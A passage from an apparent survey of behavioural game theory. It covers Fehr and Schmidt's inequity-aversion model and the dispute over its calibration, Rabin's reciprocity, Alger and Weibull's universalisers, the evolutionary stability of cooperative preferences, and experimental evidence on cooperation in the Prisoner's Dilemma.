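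To see how often such groups would form, Fehr and Schmidt based a distribution of α and β on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the responder, who should therefore reject anything below α/(1 + 2α). Proposers with β above 0.5 offer an equal split, and others offer less if they think the responder will accept it.

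In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. They chose the following distribution to fit these offers and what they knew about rejections.

| α | β | Share of people | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | anything | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | 1/4 | 4/9 |
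| 1 | 0.6 | 30% | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10% | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The probability that a random group of four contains only people with β = 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 per cent. Almost every group should therefore fail to cooperate when nobody can punish. About 61 per cent of groups contain enough enforcers to sustain full contributions when punishment is possible. Fehr and Schmidt considered these predictions roughly consistent with the 73 per cent who contributed nothing without punishment and the 80 per cent who contributed everything with it.

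The same numbers imply that strangers would never cooperate in a single simultaneous round of the standard example. At most 40 per cent of them would cooperate even with a known cooperator, and those people would need to be at least 86 per cent sure that their partner would cooperate. Yet 15 of the 28 players in the one-round game reported in section 1 cooperated. Fehr and Schmidt don't claim to explain first attempts. They used data from final rounds where they could, because players understand the game better by then.

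More strangely, the distribution implies that if one player moves first, only the selfish would open with cooperation. A selfish first mover should cooperate because they need only a one-in-three chance that the second mover will return cooperation. A first mover with α = 1 needs a three-in-four chance, so they should defect, as should everyone else in the table with a positive α.

### The dispute over the calibration

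In the pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Avner Shaked (2005), an economist at Bonn University, argued that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the numbers in these calculations to suit the results they then claimed to explain. His best example is the value β = 0.6. An equal offer in the ultimatum game shows only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5, but an enforcer in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where m was 0.4, needs a β of at least 0.6. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.59 instead, the model would have fitted the ultimatum offers just as well but predicted no enforcers.

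Setting the highest β too high would have weakened the model's prediction for one of the market games that Fehr and Schmidt used as tests. In this game, a single proposer offers a share to five competing responders. Fehr and Schmidt calculated an 83 per cent chance that a group would include a responder willing to accept anything, which lets the proposer keep nearly everything. Shaked pointed out that a proposer with a β above 5/6 would offer an equal split even then. If the highest β had been 0.84, the proposer would have kept nearly everything in only about 50 per cent of groups.

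Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a perfect correlation between α and β, and had mentioned it only in an appendix. This objection is weaker, because their model requires β to be no larger than α, which leaves only one way to combine the two distributions they had chosen. For example, the 40 per cent of people with β = 0.6 must be the 40 per cent with α = 1 or 4.

Another charge concerned a group of experiments by James Andreoni, in which five players received a return of 0.5. A single free-rider in such a group falls exactly on the boundary m(n − 1)/2, which the published result doesn't cover. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that a typing error had turned "at least" into "more than" and that their proof covers the boundary. They are right about the mathematics, but the correction means that the model predicts almost complete free-riding in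 experiments where only 54 to 66 per cent of subjects contributed nothing. Shaked compared the 73 per cent of subjects who contributed nothing across all the studies without punishment with a prediction of about 97 per cent for typical groups of four.

In a later, broader critique, *Experimental economics*, Ken Binmore and Shaked (2010) used inequity aversion as a case study of how the field could tighten its standards. They argued that a model of players who care only about money does as well as inequity aversion in the market games and in public goods games without punishment. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed their distribution in three later papers on contracts, where 60 per cent of people were selfish and 40 per cent had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

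In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt said that they had reduced four types to two because solving the contract games with four was too tedious, and that they had used the same two types in all three papers. They acknowledged that many distributions would fit the ultimatum data, and pointed out that they had called their test "rather crude" in the 1999 article. Shaked had already noted that in their later survey they described the same exercise as a calibration that gave "quantitatively accurate predictions". Fehr and Schmidt called much of this a debate about semantics. But the difference matters, because accurate predictions would be evidence that a model is true, and a crude check can only show that it is possible.

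They also defended the model's purpose, which is to explain how people who care about fairness can end up free-riding anyway. A model of pure self-interest may predict free-riding correctly, but it assumes that nobody cares about fairness, which other experiments contradict. They criticised Binmore and Shaked's alternative, that people bring social norms into the laboratory and then adjust towards an equilibrium, because it doesn't specify which norm a situation will trigger and so could fit almost any result.

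The same criticism applies in part to Fehr and Schmidt's own account of punishment. Binmore and Shaked noted that groups with fixed members contributed more than groups whose members changed, and that Fehr and Schmidt had compared their prediction with the fixed groups. Fehr and Schmidt answered that lower contributions would also be consistent with the model, since it allows any contribution from nothing to everything. But then the high contributions observed provide little support for it.

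In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked claimed that nobody had challenged their facts and denied having withdrawn their earlier criticisms. They accepted that social preferences are real and that economists have neglected them. Fehr and Schmidt wrote in their reply that they understood Binmore and Shaked not to dispute the theoretical results. The most important of these for the Prisoner's Dilemma is that no α or β makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. The dispute is about how many people have which values of α and β. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt had suggested a better test, which later experiments have tried: estimate each person's α and β in one game and use those values to predict the person's behavior in another.

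## Reciprocity, universalising and the survival of cooperative preferences

Players who dislike inequality react only to how much each player ends up with. Most people also care about intentions, and feel differently about a favour than about a payment the law required. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a model of this on three observations: people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them, they make sacrifices to hurt those who are unkind, and they do less of both as the sacrifice required grows.

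### Rabin's measure of kindness

In this model, Row's kindness to Column depends on what else Row could have done. Given the move Row expects from Column, each of Row's options gives Column a certain payoff. Rabin leaves out any option that is worse for both players than another option, and calls the midpoint between Column's highest and lowest remaining payoffs the equitable payoff. Row's kindness is Column's payoff minus the equitable payoff, divided by the gap between Column's highest and lowest payoffs across all of Row's options.

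If Row expects Column to cooperate in the standard example, Row can give Column 3 or 0. The equitable payoff is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 1.5/3 = 1/2 and defecting has a kindness of −1/2. If Row expects Column to defect, Row can give Column 5 or 1, and the kindness values are again 1/2 and −1/2. These values are the same in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

Row's effective payoff is then

U₁ = x₁ + f₂ × (1 + f₁),

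where x₁ is Row's material payoff, f₁ is Row's kindness, and f₂ is how kind Row believes Column is being. When f₂ is positive, Row gains by being kind in return. When it is negative, Row gains by being unkind.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R + 3/4 | S − 3/4 |
| **Row defects** | T + 1/4 | P − 1/4 |

Against a cooperator, Row does at least as well by cooperating if T − R is no more than 1/2. Against a defector, Row always does better by defecting, because this earns more and hurts someone who is being unkind. Reciprocity therefore never makes cooperation dominant, but with small enough stakes it produces an assurance game, as inequity aversion does.

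Rabin calls a pair of choices a fairness equilibrium if each player does best given their beliefs about the other's choice and expectations, and those beliefs are correct. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the stakes, but mutual cooperation is one only if the stakes are low. Rabin also proves that every game has a fairness equilibrium in which neither player feels kindly treated.

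### Why higher stakes weaken reciprocity

In the standard example T − R is 2, so reciprocal players are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If we divide all the payoffs by ten, mutual cooperation is worth 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 to each player and defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. It first does so when the payoffs fall to a quarter of their original size. Even at one-tenth, a player should cooperate only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the other will.

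The stakes matter because kindness has a fixed range, while material payoffs can grow without limit. The exact cut-off means little, since Rabin doesn't specify the unit in which players weigh money against kindness. He wanted to capture the tendency for material payoffs to outweigh kindness as the stakes rise. He expects most people to turn down ten cents out of a dollar in the ultimatum game, but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million. When he wrote, experiments had only partly confirmed this tendency, and he noted many anecdotes of people giving up substantial sums to reward or punish others.

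Large stakes may also undermine cooperation less when they are divided among many rounds. Rabin's *Fairness in Repeated Games* (1997) considers a long series of rounds with a fixed end, where the total stakes are large but the stakes in each round are very small. Selfish players would defect in the last round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the first. Reciprocal players can cooperate in every round. But Rabin also finds that if the total stakes are large enough, players can't keep repeating an outcome that gives either of them less than they could guarantee for themselves. In the standard example, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so no one would keep cooperating with a constant defector.

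### Intentions and expectations

Rabin's model differs most clearly from altruism and inequity aversion when one player has no choice. Suppose Column has to cooperate, like someone legally required to contribute to a public good. In the standard example, an altruist with a weight of 0.7 would still cooperate, and so would an inequity-averse player with β = 0.6. A reciprocal player would defect even at the lowest stakes, because forced cooperation is not a kindness. Rabin acknowledges that the result is this extreme only because he left ordinary altruism out of the model.

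Rabin argues that altruism cannot explain why people cooperate with those they expect to cooperate and defect on those they expect to defect, but this holds only when greed is at least as large as fear. In his example, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the altruist's threshold for cooperating is 1/2 against a cooperator and 1/5 against a defector, so anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator also cooperates with a defector. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, however, moderate altruists cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors.

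In other games, a player's best choice can depend on what they think the other player expects. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing. If the opera lover thinks the boxing fan is going to the boxing to meet them, they go too. If the opera lover thinks the boxing fan expects them at the opera but is going to the boxing anyway, they take this as hostility and may prefer to go to the opera alone. The boxing fan goes to the boxing in both cases, so no table of effective payoffs can represent the opera lover's preferences. This complication doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating is equally kind whatever the cooperator expects the other player to do.

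Resentment can also remove equilibria. In Chicken with low stakes, the player who is supposed to give way would rather defect and hurt both players than accept the other's unkindness, so neither of the usual equilibria survives.

### Acting as if the other would do the same

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) describe players who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. These players, here called universalisers, give a weight of 1 − k to the material payoff they expect and a weight of k to the payoff they would get if the other player made the same choice. They are selfish when k = 0, and when k = 1 they follow a version of Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

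| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R | (1 − k)S + kR |
| **Row defects** | (1 − k)T + kP | P |

Only Row's own payoffs appear in this table, so a universaliser doesn't need to care about Column. Nor does Row have to believe that Column will make the same choice. If Column cooperates, Row does at least as well by cooperating when R ≥ (1 − k)T + kP, or

k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

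If Column defects, Row does at least as well by cooperating when (1 − k)S + kR ≥ P, or

k ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

In the standard example these thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3, so cooperation is dominant when the weight is at least 1/2. An altruist needs a weight of at least 2/3 for cooperation to be dominant. The two weights measure different things, but the donation game gives them a common reference point because all four thresholds there equal c/b.

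| Material payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Altruist, against a cooperator / a defector | Universaliser, against a cooperator / a defector | Needed for dominance: altruist | Needed for dominance: universaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3, 1 | 1/2, 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1/4, 3/2 | 1/2, 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| 3, 2, 0, −1 (donation game) | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

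Unless greed and fear are equal, universalisers need a smaller weight than altruists to make cooperation dominant. They never need a weight of 1, because both their thresholds are below 1 whenever R is larger than P. Unlike complete altruists, complete universalisers can't get stuck in mutual defection, because they compare only the two outcomes in which both players make the same choice.

In 2017, Alger and Weibull compared the two motives and concluded that altruism does more for cooperation than universalising. They considered games where fear exceeds greed, such as the second and third in the table, and asked only when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In the second game, that equilibrium requires a weight of 1/3 for altruists and 1/2 for universalisers. Which motive does more therefore depends on whether mutual cooperation only has to be an equilibrium or cooperating has to be each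 player's best choice whatever the other does.

The threshold of 1/2 in the standard example also assumes that players must choose one move outright. If they can randomise, a universaliser with k = 0.5 who faces a cooperator values either move at 3 but a coin toss at 3.125. That is the average of 4, the toss's expected payoff against a cooperator, and 2.25, each player's expected payoff if both toss coins. A formula in the 2012 working paper of *Homo Moralis* implies that universalisers who can randomise always cooperate only if k is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here, the same as the altruist's threshold. When fear exceeds greed, randomising never helps, so the thresholds in the table still apply.

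### The similarity threshold

Ilan Fischer of the University of Haifa developed a closely related rule for players who are selfish but think that the other person is like them. Let p be the probability that the other makes the same choice as the player. Cooperating then earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting earns pP + (1 − p)T, so the player should cooperate when

p > (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)].

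This similarity threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71, in the standard example. A universaliser who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect would cooperate once k reaches 3/7. The two conditions are mathematically the same, because if the other player copied the universaliser's choice with probability 3/7 and otherwise tossed a coin, their choices would match with probability 5/7.

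Unlike k, which is a preference, p is a belief and can be wrong. Fischer's rule also requires players to treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will do. A selfish player who takes the other's choice as fixed would earn more by defecting, however similar the two players are.

### Whether these preferences can last

In the standard example, a universaliser with k = 0.6 cooperates with everyone, including selfish players, who take 5 and leave the universaliser nothing. One might therefore expect such preferences to disappear. Economists study whether they do with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In this approach, preferences determine choices, choices determine material payoffs, and the preferences of people who earn more spread through inheritance or imitation.

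In the simplest version, people meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, and selfishness prevails. A stable population must then play an equilibrium of the material game, and the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Alger and Weibull report that Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved general results of this kind. Cooperative preferences can survive if meetings aren't random or if people can see each other's preferences.

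### Meeting one's own kind

People often deal with relatives, neighbours, or others who share their religion or values. Alger and Weibull represent this tendency with an index, written here as s. A rare newcomer meets someone with the same preferences with probability s and a member of the existing population otherwise. If newcomers choose y and everyone else chooses x, a newcomer earns

(1 − s) × (payoff of y against x) + s × (payoff of y against y).

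This is what a universaliser with k = s tries to maximise. If such universalisers make up the population and their choice is the best response to itself, newcomers can't earn more by choosing anything else. Alger and Weibull prove that these universalisers resist invasion by any rare type that behaves differently, if the best response is unique. The proof doesn't require anyone to recognise anyone else's preferences.

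In the standard example, cooperators earn more than rare defectors once s is above 1/2, as they do when relatives tend to meet each other. With s = 0.3, the stable weight is also 0.3, which is below both of the universaliser's thresholds, so everyone defects. Evolution can therefore favour some morality, but too little to produce cooperation.

The main objection is that Alger and Weibull take s as given. Selfish people earn most by meeting cooperators, so they have a reason to move to where cooperators are, which would lower s. Cooperators have a reason to avoid selfish people, which would raise it. The model doesn't determine which effect is stronger. It offers the least support for the survival of cooperative preferences where strangers deal anonymously and s is close to zero.

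### Universalisers or altruists

The proof also has a gap. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, point out that universalisers count as stable when no equilibrium exists, even though their behaviour and payoffs are then undefined. The standard example has a similar problem at k = 0.4 if players can't randomise and everyone must make the same choice. Each universaliser would defect on a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so neither choice is a best response to itself. The 2012 working paper already acknowledged such wins "by walk over" and suggested limiting the model to preferences that guarantee an equilibrium.

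Allowing randomisation closes the gap, but the result then depends on what universalisers imagine the other player doing. If they imagine the other player making the same final move, then with k = s = 0.6 in the standard example they always cooperate and earn 3. Rare altruists with a weight of 0.6 would defect about one time in five and earn about 3.02, so they could invade.

If universalisers instead imagine the other player tossing the same weighted coin, they cooperate seven times in eight, as do altruists with a weight of 0.6 among themselves. Akdeniz and colleagues prove in general that when universalisers reason this way, every equilibrium between them is also an equilibrium between altruists. An earlier paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* (2020), gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central result and a way to repair that result. It also shows that if any preference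 is stable when players can randomise, its holders behave like altruists.

This dispute is about which cooperative preference survives, and the advantage of meeting one's own kind doesn't depend on how it is settled.

### Preferences that others can see

If players can recognise each other's preferences, a cooperative player can treat selfish partners differently, though whether this helps depends on the game. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, altruists with a weight of 0.5 can cooperate with each other and earn 3 each. They defect when they recognise a selfish partner, which leaves both with 2. Selfish players earn 2 with any partner, so altruists earn more on average as long as they manage to coordinate on cooperation.

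The same altruists do badly in the standard example because they cooperate even with a partner they know to be selfish. Bester and Güth (1998) found a similar pattern in games where players choose how much effort to make. Altruism that others can observe is stable when one player's extra effort makes effort more worthwhile for the other, but selfishness prevails when that extra effort makes it less worthwhile.

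Preferences that make cooperation dominant solve the Prisoner's Dilemma most completely, but they are also the easiest to exploit, because players who hold them cooperate even with partners they recognise as selfish. Recognising a partner's preferences therefore doesn't protect these players. It does protect players who cooperate only with cooperators, such as those with strong inequity aversion or, at low stakes, Rabin's reciprocal players.

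Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when preferences are fully visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which in the standard example means mutual cooperation. If everyone defected, newcomers could defect against the existing population and cooperate with one another. They would earn as much as everyone else against the existing population and more against one another. Even occasional recognition can be enough to give them this advantage. If two conditional cooperators recognise each other in 5 per cent of their meetings and defect in the rest, they average 1.1 instead of 1.

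### Preferences that people can fake

These results assume that what players see is true, but selfish people gain by appearing cooperative. Suppose that nearly everyone in the standard example is a conditional cooperator, and that a selfish person passes as one with probability m. The impostor earns 5 when the disguise works and 1 when it fails, for an average of 1 + 4m, which is more than the cooperators' 3 when m is above one half. If anyone can perfectly copy a sign of good character, it keeps impostors out only if copying it reduces their payoff by more than 2, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Displaying the sign must also reduce real cooperators' payoff by less than 2, or they would do better to defect without displaying it.

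Imitation also makes the sign less informative, which matters for the result about occasional recognition. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, explains that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's players sometimes receive a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. Even very rare signals of this kind can destabilise an equilibrium like mutual defection. Pardo shows that almost uninformative signals can't do so, however often players receive them. A small group of cooperators therefore gains more from occasionally recognising each other reliably than from having a vague impression of everyone they meet.

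Another objection is to the whole approach's assumption that players always maximise a fixed set of preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that other-regarding preferences may no longer be stable once players can use other kinds of strategy. It suggests that the costs of learning and carrying out strategies may be critical. If a separate rule for every situation is hard to learn, a general concern for others that works tolerably well in many games could still survive, even if each game has some other rule that would earn more.

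## What experiments show about preferences and cooperation

Models of altruism, inequity aversion, reciprocity and universalising differ on which payoffs affect whether people cooperate, so experimenters can test them by changing T, R, P or S and counting how many people cooperate. The table shows what each model predicts for a player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate.

| Change | Altruism | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity | Universalising |
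|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher R | more cooperation | more | more | more |
| Higher P | less | less | less | less |
| Higher T | less if the player expects cooperation, more if they expect defection | less | less | less |
| Higher S | less if the player expects cooperation, more if they expect defection | depends on α and β | more | more |
| All payoffs doubled | no change | no change | less | no change |

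A selfish player defects in every row. Since all four models make the same predictions about R and P, experiments that vary only those payoffs can provide evidence against selfishness but can't show which model is right.

### One choice, four rewards

In the simplest such test, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, make a single choice each (*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2016). T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while R was $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. The players didn't know until after they chose that they would also be asked to guess what percentage of people had cooperated.

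| R | Cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess | Weight a that makes cooperation dominant | β needed to cooperate with a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | 28% | 2 | 0.67 |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 35% | 1 | 0.50 |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 30% | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 43% | 1/5 | 0.17 |

(The last two columns follow from the formulas in earlier sections. A footnote in the article gives altruism thresholds for R = 3 that belong to R = 5.)

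Cooperation rose with R, as every model except selfishness predicts. The game with R = 6 is a donation game in which a player pays $1 to give the other $5. An altruist who puts a weight above 1/5 on the other player's payoff should cooperate in that game whatever they expect the other to do, yet 40 per cent of players defected.

### Risk, temptation and the gain from cooperating

Studies that vary the other payoffs disagree about which of them matter. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies covering more than 3,500 participants. It measured the risk of cooperating as (P − S)/P and the temptation to defect as (T − R)/T. Risk best explained the differences between one-shot games, and temptation best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded on the London School of Economics' business blog that policymakers would probably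 achieve more by reducing the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed her data and reached a different conclusion. Of the 73 games she classed as one-shot, only 36 satisfied both T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Among those, the estimated effect of risk was less than a fifth of its original size and no longer statistically significant. With so few games, a real effect could have gone undetected. Risk may also matter more when T + S is larger than 2R, because raising S then makes an outcome with a high total payoff more attractive.

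Gächter and colleagues then designed eight games that varied risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R, one at a time. For one experiment, they recruited 162 British students and 160 online workers to play all eight games without learning any results until the end. Three students and 39 workers dropped out. In another experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when each measure rose by 0.1.

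| Measure | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.9 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Temptation | −4.1 | −5.1 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Gain from mutual cooperation | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1.8 |

Only the gain from mutual cooperation mattered in all three groups. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people noticed temptation when they could compare several games, but not when they saw only one. Risk may have had little effect because people who expect the other player to defect mostly want to defect anyway.

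Universalising fits this pattern well, because a universaliser compares R with P whatever they expect the other player to do. Fischer's similarity rule also fits it well. An older measure, K = (R − P)/(T − S), also predicted cooperation in these experiments, and Fischer's similarity threshold equals 1/(1 + K). But Gächter and colleagues didn't set out to test theories, and they list several other motives that could produce the same result, including a preference for a larger total payoff.

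### Equality or a larger total

When both players receive the same reward, raising it increases the total, the lower payoff and each player's own payoff at once. In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) separated these effects by making the rewards unequal. They had 150 undergraduates at a private Californian university play six games with no feedback in between. In four of the games, T, P and S were again 7, 2 and 1.

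If a player gets $4 from mutual cooperation, raising the other player's reward from $4 to $6 should make someone who values the total more willing to cooperate and someone who dislikes being behind less willing. It shouldn't affect someone who cares only about their own payoff and the lower of the two payoffs. Cooperation fell from 37 to 24 per cent when the other player's reward rose. Among players who would get $6, cooperation was 51 per cent if the other would also get $6 and 36 per cent if the other would get only $4.

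Schneider and Shields concluded that inequality between players' payoffs matters more than the total, at least when players choose at the same time. An experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) is consistent with this. Players could commit beforehand to paying each other for cooperating, much as in the contracts of section 3. Mutual cooperation was most likely when the two promised payments were identical, and more likely when the payments brought the players' rewards closer together than when they drove them apart.

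The effect nearly disappeared, however, when players chose second and knew the other had cooperated. Of those who would get $4, 37 per cent cooperated when the other would also get $4 and 35 per cent when the other would get $6. Those who would get $6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in both cases. A simple dislike of inequality should matter most when the unequal outcome is certain. Perhaps unequal rewards make players doubt each other, although the guesses Schneider and Shields collected changed by only a few points.

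### Almost nobody cooperates with a known defector

The second movers' choices also directly test whether cooperation was dominant for anyone, because a player for whom it is dominant cooperates even after seeing the other defect. The table shows averages across the two groups of 75 students for the three games with equal rewards.

| R | Choosing at the same time | Second, after cooperation | Second, after defection |
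|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 29% | 30% | 6% |
| $4 | 36% | 39% | 5% |
| $6 | 50% | 57% | 4% |

Across all six games, no group cooperated with a defector more than 8 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence against altruism with a fixed weight. At R = 6, an altruist needs the same weight of 1/5 to cooperate with a defector as with a cooperator, so the last two figures in the bottom row should be equal. At R = 3, an altruist needs a weight of 2 after cooperation and only 1/5 after defection, so cooperation should have been more common after defection. The students instead cooperated more often after cooperation, as both inequity aversion and reciprocity predict.

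For most of these cooperators, then, the effective game was an assurance game. At R = 6, cooperating first earned an average of $3.87 against these second movers, compared with $2.20 for defecting first, so even a selfish first mover who knew the figures would have cooperated. About half of the first movers did. At R = 3, defecting first earned more.

### How much depends on expectations

People who expect more cooperation are more likely to cooperate, which is consistent with most cooperation being conditional. Among the players in Santa Barbara, 4 per cent of those who expected a cooperation rate below 10 per cent cooperated, compared with 52 per cent of those who guessed between 50 and 60 per cent and all 12 of those who guessed 90 per cent or more. Gächter and colleagues found that people whose guess was ten percentage points higher were four to six percentage points more likely to cooperate.

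These figures probably overstate the effect of expectations on choices, because choices also affect what people say they expect. Someone who has just cooperated may prefer to think that most others did too, or assume that others are like them. Charness and colleagues therefore asked 199 people who hadn't played to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess rose from 46 per cent at R = 3 to 63 per cent at R = 6, so people expect more cooperation when the reward is higher, even when they have no choice of their own to justify. But the guesses rose less steeply than actual cooperation.

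Payoffs affect cooperation in two ways, by changing what people want to do and by changing what they expect of others. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, expectations accounted for 15 to 37 per cent of the effects of temptation and of the gain from mutual cooperation, where those effects were significant. Their method of dividing the effects assumes that nothing else influences both expectations and choices, which is unlikely.

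The second movers' choices show the importance of expectations without this problem, because they knew what the first mover had done. At R = 6, their cooperation rate differed by 53 percentage points depending on whether the first mover had cooperated or defected. Raising R from 3 to 6 changed the rate by 27 points if the first mover had cooperated and hardly at all if the first mover had defected.

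### Current estimates of α and β

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) is the best summary of how much people dislike inequality. It combines 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average α was 0.467 (95 per cent interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average β was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396).

In the standard example, a player needs a β of at least 0.4 to cooperate with a known cooperator. The interval for the average ends just below this. Correcting for selective publication raises the average to 0.400, where a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The average person in these studies would therefore defect or, on the corrected estimate, be indifferent, even if they were certain that the other player would cooperate. In terms of altruism, a β of 0.331 means that a player who is ahead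 gives the other player's money about half the weight of their own.

Many people can have a β above 0.4 even when the average is lower. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, 40 per cent do, although the mean is only 0.315. That mean is close to the new estimate, but their mean α of 0.85 now looks too high. Nunnari and Pozzi also found that α was no larger than β in 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and that the two were practically uncorrelated (0.04). Both results count against Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions that nobody's β exceeds their α and that the two are perfectly correlated.

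The estimates also depend on the method. When people choose between divisions of money, the unweighted average is 0.12 for α and 0.31 for β. In estimates from games, where the other person also acts, α rises to 0.63 and β falls to 0.11. Players may be reacting to what the other person did as well as to who has more. If the lower β applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion explains even less of the cooperation people show.

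The average values also predict too little cooperation in the game with R = 6. A player with α = 0.467 and β = 0.331 should cooperate there only if at least 79 per cent sure that the other player will, but the cooperators' average guess was 68 per cent. Some of them must have had unusual values of α and β, or some other reason to cooperate. Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness's review *Social Preferences* (2024) also covers reciprocity and guilt aversion, a reluctance to fall short of what others expect. It concludes that purely self-interested people are a minority.

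### Predicting a person's choices from another game

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran the cross-game test of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt had suggested. Each person played an ultimatum game, a dictator game (one person divides a sum and the other has no say), a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The average α was 1.18 and the average β was 0.47. Inequity aversion predicted the behaviour of the group as a whole but did less well for individuals, so a model can get the number of cooperators in each game about right and still be wrong about who they are.

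Psychologists use a broader measure called social value orientation. They ask people to choose between several ways of dividing money with a stranger and turn the answers into a score that runs from selfish to generous. The students in Schneider and Shields's experiment did 15 of these tasks, and their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with how often they cooperated. That is high for such research, but the scores still account for only about a quarter of the variation in cooperation. In a meta-analysis of 82 studies, Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) found an average correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation was weaker in studies that paid participants (0.23) than in those that didn't (0.39).

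Generosity appears to matter even less in repeated games. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) compared giving in a dictator game with play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People who gave more also cooperated more, but only when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium among selfish players. Dreber and colleagues concluded that people cooperate in repeated games mainly because it earns them more in the long run.

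The effect of the probability that players meet again supports this. Charness and colleagues compared their results with those of Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), who used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 and continued each game with probability q.

| R | Lowest q at which selfish players can cooperate | Cooperation at q = 1/2 | Cooperation at q = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 18% | 59% |
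| 48 | 0.08 | 35% | 76% |

A longer expected future made cooperation much more common, but many players still defected when cooperation could have been an equilibrium. At q = 1/2, cooperation was even lower than in the Santa Barbara one-shot games with similar values of K. Players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment played many repeated games in one session and could learn from them, while those in Santa Barbara chose only once. This fits Binmore's view that people cooperate more on their first attempts than after they gain experience.

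### Whether cooperators understand the game

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that much of this cooperation is a mistake. In *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013), they compared ordinary public goods games with a version that didn't tell players their contributions helped others. People contributed at similar levels in both. When the experimenters made the benefit to others more obvious, contributions fell.

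In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. The players fell into the same types as people do with human partners, including "conditional cooperators" who contributed more when the computers did. Players who misunderstood how to maximize their earnings contributed more, and the usual test questions didn't ensure that players understood. If people match a computer's contributions, matching a human partner's doesn't prove that they are motivated by fairness or reciprocity.

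Some of the evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma also suggests confusion. Gächter and colleagues required participants to correctly answer eight questions about each game's payoffs before choosing. Even so, roughly a third of the players in the eight-game experiment responded to higher temptation in the wrong direction at least once, for example by cooperating only in the more tempting game. In the one-game experiment, most participants seem to have expected the other player to choose whichever option was labelled A, regardless of the payoffs.

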